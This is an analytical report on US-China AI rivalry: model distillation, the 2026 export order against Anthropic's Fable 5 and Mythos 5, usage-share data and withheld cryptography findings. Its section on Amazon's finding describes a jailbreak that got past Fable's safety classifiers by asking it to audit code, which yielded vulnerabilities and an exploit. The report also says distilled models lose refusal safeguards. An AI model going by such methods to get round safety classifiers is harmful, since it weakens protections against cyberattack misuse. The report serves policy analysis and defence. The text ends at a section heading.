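In a typical project, described in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their account was one of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals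 to companies short of compute because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times.

Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and the results show which abilities those models kept. The AIME and MATH benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of hard science questions with four possible answers.

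| **Model** | **Parameters used per token** | **AIME** | **MATH** | **GPQA** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25 percent it would get by guessing. A likely reason is that science questions require many facts, which a small model has little room to store. This limit matters for the small models that Chinese manufacturers want to run cheaply, but much less for a very large model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

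Distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad ability. Distilled models can do well on the kinds of tasks their developers chose and badly on others, which may be part of why open models lag further on private tests than on public ones. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared this to schools that teach pupils to pass tests.

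Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. That is plausible, because a set of training answers about programming contains few refusals. But the developer of a distilled model could add its own safeguards, so their absence is partly the developer's choice.

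A developer that relies on distillation needs access to each new American model to keep up, because the answers it collects reflect what the teacher model could do when it produced them. If access ends, those answers are still of some use, but they contain nothing from the teacher's successor.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of its terms. On September 8, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, Z.ai and the Shanghai start-up StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The US advisory says the Chinese government probably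 knew, and it calls distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development.

The advisory names dozens of American models but includes little of the evidence for the list, and some details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 after their original releases, so the agencies may have combined several distillation campaigns in their account. The original R1, which alarmed Washington, came out in January 2025, so only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to it.

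The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. As scaling01 noted, Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, and the Commerce Department's June order made it unavailable for more than half of that time. Moonshot would therefore have had about 18 days to collect data through the public service. That would be long enough to gather material for the last stages of training, when most of Moonshot's copying took place according to the advisory, but K3 must have had most of its ability already.

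At least some of these accusations came from American companies, which would gain if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. The agencies published the advisory about two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI at a summit. Neither fact makes the accusation false, and the Chinese research papers that Reuters found confirm that the practice is common.

China has offered two defenses. When Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*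 (2026).

Distillation is standard, as claimed, which explains why the legal position is weak. It is not illegal in itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic use contracts to restrict training competing models on their outputs. Mao's claim of self-reliance is harder to reconcile with the documents, which show researchers at Alibaba and leading universities openly using the outputs of American models. However, Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distill American models in particular.

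### How much of the catching up it explains

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, argues against the official's view in more detail. It says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterward from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at problems, so another company's outputs are of little use. DeepSeek showed early on that a model could learn to reason this way without any distilled examples, though less efficiently.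 Zyphra also distills other developers' models, so the researcher has some interest in defending the practice.

The starting point that distillation provides can still be valuable. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and its developer lets it make 16 attempts at each problem. The model will have a success to learn from on only about 1.6 percent of the problems. If a few thousand distilled examples raise its success rate to 5 percent per attempt, that share rises to about 56 percent. A developer can get past the slow start without distillation by generating many more attempts, which the essay calls a bit inefficient in compute. That inefficiency matters little to a company with plenty of chips, but Chinese developers are short of compute. Cutting off distillation would therefore hurt them more while chip controls are in force.

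The essay also points out that American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts to do the same, but prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. If so, an effective ban on distillation would raise their costs and delay them, but they could eventually replace what they lost.

Epoch AI took a position between these two. It estimated, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of general ability with several times less compute. The savings can be much larger on a single benchmark. At the time, Anthropic was spending over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubted that distillation could make up for a gap of that size. It also expected developers to still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch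 AI's view seems to fit the evidence best, because it explains how Chinese developers can stay close with far fewer chips and why they still spend so much on their own experiments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion from the same accusation. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day of the advisory. A developer that only copied would stay behind, but one that also does original research can put the compute it saves by copying into that work. Copying also narrows the gap, which makes it easier to overtake the leader.

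### If the access ends

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that the newest GPT and Claude models leave a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious, according to Parekh. The agencies' advisory had recommended giving weaker answers, improving detection and sharing more information between companies. Companies give up much less with these measures than by withholding a model from everyone, since ordinary customers can keep using it. But honest customers may get worse answers without knowing why if a company misjudges them.

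In an internal discussion in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from about three to six. Parekh took the estimate from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, so it is secondhand. But DeepSeek's researchers know better than most outsiders how much they depend on the outputs of American models, and they had little reason to exaggerate or understate it among themselves.

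If they are right, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. Losing it would set them back considerably, but it would not put the frontier out of their reach. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so a nine-month gap would be only slightly larger than usual.

The estimate doesn't establish whether the gap would stop growing at nine months. If losing American outputs slowed Chinese developers to three quarters of the American speed, a gap of four and a half months would reach nine after a year and a half and keep growing. If they were instead delayed once, while they hired experts and built their own training material, the gap would widen and then stay the same. For policy, whether the gap keeps growing matters more than the nine-month figure. Models available by early December can't show which will happen, because Moonshot released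 Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks after the American companies tightened their defenses.

Distillation also makes it safer for American companies to slow down, because Chinese developers that depend on American releases would slow down too. In *America First*, mtslive pointed out that American companies could preserve their lead by continuing to improve their models internally in the meantime. mtslive acknowledged that this is speculation, because there is no good measure of how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

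tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want to know the same thing. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They single out distillation in the second part because it plausibly has a large influence and American companies can do something about it. A lag in months can't separate the two parts. A Chinese industry that copies everything and one that invents everything could both be five months behind today, but only the one that copies would slow down if American releases did.

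### How long an ability stays exclusive

Stopping distillation prevents rivals from copying a model's answers, but they can still work out how to build something similar. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners ran soon after the first showed it was possible. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute.

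A developer that knows something is possible still has to build it. Epoch AI noted that even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leader would move on in the meantime. Methods also flow both ways, since American developers read Chinese papers. This kind of imitation limits how long a lead lasts, but it does little to help the follower get ahead.

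The release of Claude Mythos Preview is a rough test of whether restricting access to a model lengthens the time rivals need to catch up. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 but gave it only to participants in a limited program, so Chinese developers could not simply sign up and train on its outputs. On October 23, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AI Security Institute judged comparable at hacking to Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same series as the preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the preview, Moonshot matched the ability that had worried Anthropic most within six and a half months of the announcement, and within eight months of February 24, when Anthropic's own staff got the model.

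Measures of general ability don't clearly show whether K3.1 Pro had also caught up overall. But six and a half months is close to the usual delay before Chinese models catch up, so there is no clear sign that the restriction lengthened the delay.

Only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 Pro, a model of about the same overall ability. This makes the test imperfect, because a Chinese developer that wanted a teacher model of that quality could have used OpenAI's. The Mythos Preview case is therefore good evidence that one company gains little exclusivity by holding back alone, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every American developer held back at once.

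Moonshot claims that its model became good at hacking without anyone setting out to teach it. If that is accurate, rivals may develop the same dangerous ability simply by training a strong programming model, without seeing another model's answers.

A restricted release can still be worthwhile if the people who get early access use the time well, since six months is enough to repair a good deal of software. Restricting release also lets a company use its best model to speed up its own research while competitors have no access to it, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years. But the company gives up revenue.

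### Withheld weaknesses in cryptography

The same problem arose in December 2026 with a discovery instead of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

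Officials had already revealed part of the secret on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day, while the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in their joint notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The companies then confirmed that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected because they use different mathematics.

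Defenders needed this information to know what to switch to. Every other research group can also learn from it that the older systems contain flaws that AI can find. Neither company has named an algorithm, so rivals still have to search, but they now know the search is worth paying for.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports" (December 2026). In a joint statement, the companies promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not announce a pause.

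The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026). Goldwasser wants careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research. The NSA also has interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

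Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is evidence for Goldwasser's view. They have not said whether they found the same flaws, so this doesn't prove that any particular flaw will soon be found again. But both developers gained the ability to find flaws of this kind at roughly the same time. If each developer with a good enough model has a 10 percent chance per month of finding a given flaw, the first finder can expect to keep it secret for about ten months with one such competitor, but for less than two and a half months with five.

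A pause would keep American companies from finding more flaws but would not lower a foreign developer's chances of finding them. The best argument for the NSA's request is that spies could steal each new finding, and a small team is easier to guard than two large companies. This is more a reason to limit who knows about the results, which the companies say they have done, than a reason to stop looking.

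Secrecy helps here only until people replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to do it by the first half of 2027. If the best unreleased Chinese model is about six months behind theirs, its developer could start finding similar flaws around the time the two companies finish switching. It could also happen sooner, because the two companies made their discoveries some time before December. Organizations that keep to the old schedule would be exposed for years after that.

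## What happened when Washington held back American models

In June 2026 the US government twice kept new American models from most of the people who wanted to use them. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led the company to shut both down, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both limits lasted less than three weeks. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, and its traffic then grew several times over. Usage data suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 contributed much more to this growth than the order did, although many commentators concluded that Washington had driven customers to Chinese developers.

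### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyberdefense program. Customers took up Fable quickly. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI developers. Over four days, Fable received 22 requests there for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic had previously offered, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

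The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. Politis reported that the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, also lost access. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

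The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People on the government's side said they had told the company that this release would be the first test of Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. They said Anthropic dismissed their first concerns and claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By that account, the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

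All of these people are anonymous and have a side to defend, but the accounts agree that officials made requests before giving orders. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Other developers could therefore see what might happen to a company that refused such a request.

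### What Amazon found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also makes its own models, so its commercial interests were mixed.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

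Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

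The design of Fable's safeguards may explain why the two sides described the same event so differently. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, it sets them to block many harmless requests too. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore have reached only this margin, or may have reached the dangerous abilities behind it. Amazon did get past the safeguards, but the two sides dispute how far it got. Anthropic thinks it reached only the margin.

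Anthropic's version seems more likely, although the company had an incentive to play the flaw down. Its claim about the other models is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it, while the government has published no evidence. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Commerce lifted the order 18 days after issuing it. A method that gave access to everything Mythos could do would probably have taken longer to block. But officials first had to decide without knowing how the repair would go, when they faced a possible flaw in the safeguards around a model series that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release broadly.

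### Which law Commerce used

Commerce did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. It had never sent one this broad. The order covered every foreign national and applied to models that had never been under export controls.

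The notice that ended the order supports this reading. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls "in the June 12 letter" and said that exports, reexports and deemed exports of the two models no longer required a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. These are standard terms in export law. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, requiring a license for each foreigner amounted to a ban.

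The order also applied to people who used the models over the internet without receiving their weights. BIS had long held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, so Anthropic might have had grounds for a challenge. It complied instead, and whether the order could legally cover remote use is still unsettled.

Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the ban. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026) collected reactions from the night of the ban in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that a ban covering a developer's own foreign staff would lead many Chinese-born researchers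 to go home. Their return would help China in a way that usage data can't measure, though three weeks was hardly long enough for anyone to move.

### The terms of return

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it withdrew the order, and Fable returned the next day. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first, but only to American organizations, makes sense if officials worried less about what the models could do than about who might get them. Lutnick's notice does refer to "diversion risks", the usual term for goods ending up with the wrong buyer.

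Anthropic accepted some loss of quality. Its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The company also made several promises to the government:

- Officials get early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and can test its safeguards before a broad release.
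- Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks quickly and reports them, and shares its intelligence on misuse before publishing it.
- It sets aside staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research and government testing.
- It works with other developers on a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this might have prevented the June order if officials had accepted Anthropic's scores.

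Nobody has said which of these changes persuaded Commerce. As Bove noted, the risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time threatened the company's planned stock market listing, so it had good reason to settle quickly on terms it might otherwise have resisted.

Fable also came back with tighter usage limits. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a short period they would have to pay extra. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about both the limits and the blocked requests. Anthropic seems to have set the limits for commercial reasons, not as part of its deal with the government. The limits make later data harder to interpret, because a customer who used little Fable in July may have been put off by the price.

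### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. This was the US government's first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 the next day to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer.

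OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, so the request delayed it by about 12 days.

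Nobody reported a jailbreak in this case, and Commerce issued no order. The request weakens the theory that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that Washington had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out one company.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Trump's executive order of June 2 states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued on June 26 that the order had created such a requirement in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion in August. It acknowledged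 that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that together they did: the order against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, OpenAI complied two weeks later, and officials then decided when GPT-5.6 could go on general sale.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official disputed this, saying that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story.

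"Licensing" is literally correct for Fable and Mythos, because the June 12 letter required a license. The term fits GPT-5.6 more loosely, because OpenAI was legally free to refuse, although it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best product.

An informal system may also be harder to challenge in court than a formal one. Just Security had argued that the administration needed authority from Congress to require permits for new models, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without it. But the order against Anthropic probably relied on a law Congress had already passed, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

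Most of these critics think the government should have some power over dangerous models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let a president hold back one company's model while clearing a favored competitor's. Just Security added that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be left with only private, one-off orders.

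In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order called for, but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. A published rule with a fixed deadline would let a company plan its launches and tell customers what to expect. Delays of 12 and 18 days are short compared with a Chinese lag of two to five months, but under an unpublished rule nobody outside the government can say how long the next delay will be.

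### Anthropic's lost share on OpenRouter

The most detailed attempt to measure who gained from the order is the blog post *Quantitative Analysis*. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account, and groups the traffic by model developer for each week of June. By its count, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6 percent two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7 percent. The post concluded that Z.ai's GLM had taken Anthropic's share.

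It put total traffic at 29 trillion tokens in the launch week and 32 trillion in the week of June 23. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have processed 6.6 trillion tokens in the later week. It processed 5.6 trillion, so by this measure it was losing about 1 trillion tokens a week.

The launch week is a high baseline, however, because it included Fable's first days. Measured against Anthropic's 19.1 percent share in the week before the launch, the loss is only about half a trillion tokens. Anthropic also processed more tokens in late June, without Fable, than the approximately 4.6 trillion it processed in the week before the launch.

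The post's figures have other problems. The shares of its eight developers add up to 99.8 percent in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for Alibaba, Mistral, Nvidia and everyone else on OpenRouter. OpenRouter itself reported 47.1 trillion tokens for the launch week, according to Digital Today, compared with the post's 29 trillion. Part of the difference is that the post counts only prompts, while OpenRouter also counts the models' answers. But the post's volumes for individual developers look about right. It implies 4.5 trillion tokens for MiniMax, and OpenRouter's own figures put MiniMax's main model at 4.1 trillion. The post probably left many smaller developers out of its total, in which case Anthropic's real share that week was closer to 13 percent.

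The estimate of lost tokens depends on how fast total traffic grew. The post has total traffic rising by about a fifth from the first week of June to the second, while OpenRouter's own totals rose by 6 percent. If total traffic did not grow after the launch week, Anthropic lost only 0.3 trillion tokens a week, the amount by which its own volume fell.

The zero for Z.ai is also wrong. The post's daily figures show that GLM-5.1, the previous model, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The weekly shares for Z.ai match the daily traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, so they evidently omit the older model. The table adds it back, using the post's totals, and sums the published shares of the five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai).

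| **Week** | **Anthropic** | **Z.ai, as published** | **Z.ai, with GLM-5.1** | **Five Chinese developers, as published** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 1.8% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 1.3% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% | 65.8% |

Z.ai still gained a lot, but the combined share of Chinese developers fell by almost two points after the order because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost more than Z.ai gained. So much of Z.ai's new traffic in this sample may have come from other Chinese developers.

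### The order or the new model

GLM-5.2 came out in the same week that Fable went offline, so weekly figures can't separate the effects of the two events. The post also confuses the timing. It says Z.ai released the model on June 16, one day after the ban, but the ban came on June 12. According to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model on June 13, and Z.ai published the weights on June 16.

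Z.ai used the ban in its marketing. According to GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026), it opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers at 17:21, the same time of day that Anthropic had received the order, which looks like a deliberate joke. But Z.ai can't have trained a large new model overnight, so the order could have affected the timing of the launch and the attention it got, but not the quality of the model.

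The daily figures point to the launch as the main cause. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the ban, GLM traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its average for early June. It should have risen that day if developers had left Fable for Z.ai. Traffic rose to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, as GLM-5.2 became generally available, and then settled at around 330 billion. OpenRouter's data would miss any developers who went straight to Z.ai's subscription over the weekend, but those who stayed on OpenRouter did not rush to the GLM model already available there.

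Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to Z.ai, that would explain only about half of Z.ai's growth of 1.9 trillion tokens a week. Moving to Z.ai was also not the obvious choice, because most customers had used Fable for less than four days and could return to Opus 4.8.

Cheap Chinese models had also been gaining quickly before Washington restricted American ones. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May, the month before the ban, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* reports that DeepSeek had also led OpenRouter since mid-May. Both gains followed the launch of its V4 models. A strong, cheap new model can evidently gain more than Z.ai did in June, even while every American model is available.

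### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and they are unusually willing to switch models. Programming made up more than half of its tokens by the end of 2025, according to Dataconomy. Much of the traffic comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a long task, so small differences in price add up. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that Chinese open-weight models are used especially heavily in agents run by American companies. A high Chinese share on OpenRouter therefore partly reflects American businesses looking for cheap tokens.

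The data leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps, and companies that buy directly from a developer or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its figures do not describe the whole market or count users or spending. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla's AI blog, notes that the data also miss models that companies run on their own computers.

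These gaps bias the June figures in opposite directions. Developers on OpenRouter can change models in minutes, so a move away from Anthropic should appear there earlier and more strongly than in the rest of the market. The figures show a small move, but they exclude the traffic of any customers who responded to the order by running an open-weight model privately.

Token counts also overstate how much work is done by models that use more tokens per task. In one comparison in *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A developer who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would add more than twice as many tokens to Z.ai's total as the move removed from OpenAI's.

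### What customers paid

Spending is a better measure than tokens of whether Anthropic can pay for its next model, and it changed much less. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, about its April level. Total spending rose by 27 percent that month, so customers still spent about 19 percent more on Anthropic's models than in May. OpenAI's share rose by nearly three points, which suggests most of the share Anthropic lost went to an American competitor. Models from the gateway's Chinese open-weight developers handled 29 percent of tokens in June but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending.

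In July, with Fable back, Anthropic's share of spending returned to 65 percent, while its share of tokens was 30 percent, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Total spending grew by another 37 percent, so spending on Anthropic's models rose by nearly half in a month. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* notes that the company had received more than 60 percent of spending on the gateway every month since December 2025, including the month of the ban.

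Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, tracks American businesses more broadly. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that 43.5 percent of them paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 points from June. Fable sold less well than Ramp expected, making up 8 percent of these businesses' spending on Anthropic that month, compared with 28 percent for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) thought Fable's high price was the reason. If Fable sold modestly even when everyone could buy it, 18 days without it can't have cost Anthropic very much.

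These figures are only proxies for Anthropic's revenue. Vercel values tokens at list prices and counts only traffic through its gateway. Ramp covers American companies, while the order targeted foreigners. A foreign government that quietly decided against Claude in June would not appear in either dataset.

### OpenRouter from July to November

Chinese models kept gaining on OpenRouter long after Commerce lifted the order. Asplund estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that they grew from a small part of the service's usage in March to more than half by the summer, and that their volume rose sevenfold between March and August. Z.ai was handling about 570 billion tokens a day by then, up from 330 billion in late June. It was still well behind DeepSeek, at 3 trillion, and Tencent, at 1.8 trillion, neither of which had gained share when Fable disappeared.

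In the week to September 9, no Claude model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter. GPT-5.6 Luna, a version of the model that OpenAI had held back in June, ranked second with 12.9 trillion tokens. It was the most used American model on the service despite the earlier limited release.

Anthropic had a model in the top ten again by mid-November. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 7 trillion tokens a week, more than all of Anthropic's models had processed in late June by the blog post's count. But DeepSeek's leading model handled 58 trillion. Anthropic was selling more tokens to these developers than before the ban, but the market had grown much faster because of cheap models.

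OpenRouter also publishes each developer's share of requests. In the week of November 2, Z.ai had 7.4 percent and Anthropic 5.8 percent. These shares aren't comparable with the 17.6 percent from June, because that figure counts tokens and a single request can contain a few hundred tokens or many thousands. The request data do show that the service's traffic is unstable, since Z.ai's requests fell by 38 percent in that week. Anthropic's token volume, by contrast, fell by only about 5 percent in the two weeks after the government made it withdraw its best model.

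## Whether customers lost to restrictions stay lost

Andrew Ng's argument against withholding American models holds only if most customers who leave don't return. The June order lasted 18 days, too short to test this directly, so the best evidence comes from how buyers of AI models usually behave and from older American export restrictions. Most developers and chatbot users change models so readily that no supplier keeps or loses them for long. Losses last longer when a government sets its own standard or a buyer designs American products out of its equipment.

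### Four reasons to choose a Chinese model

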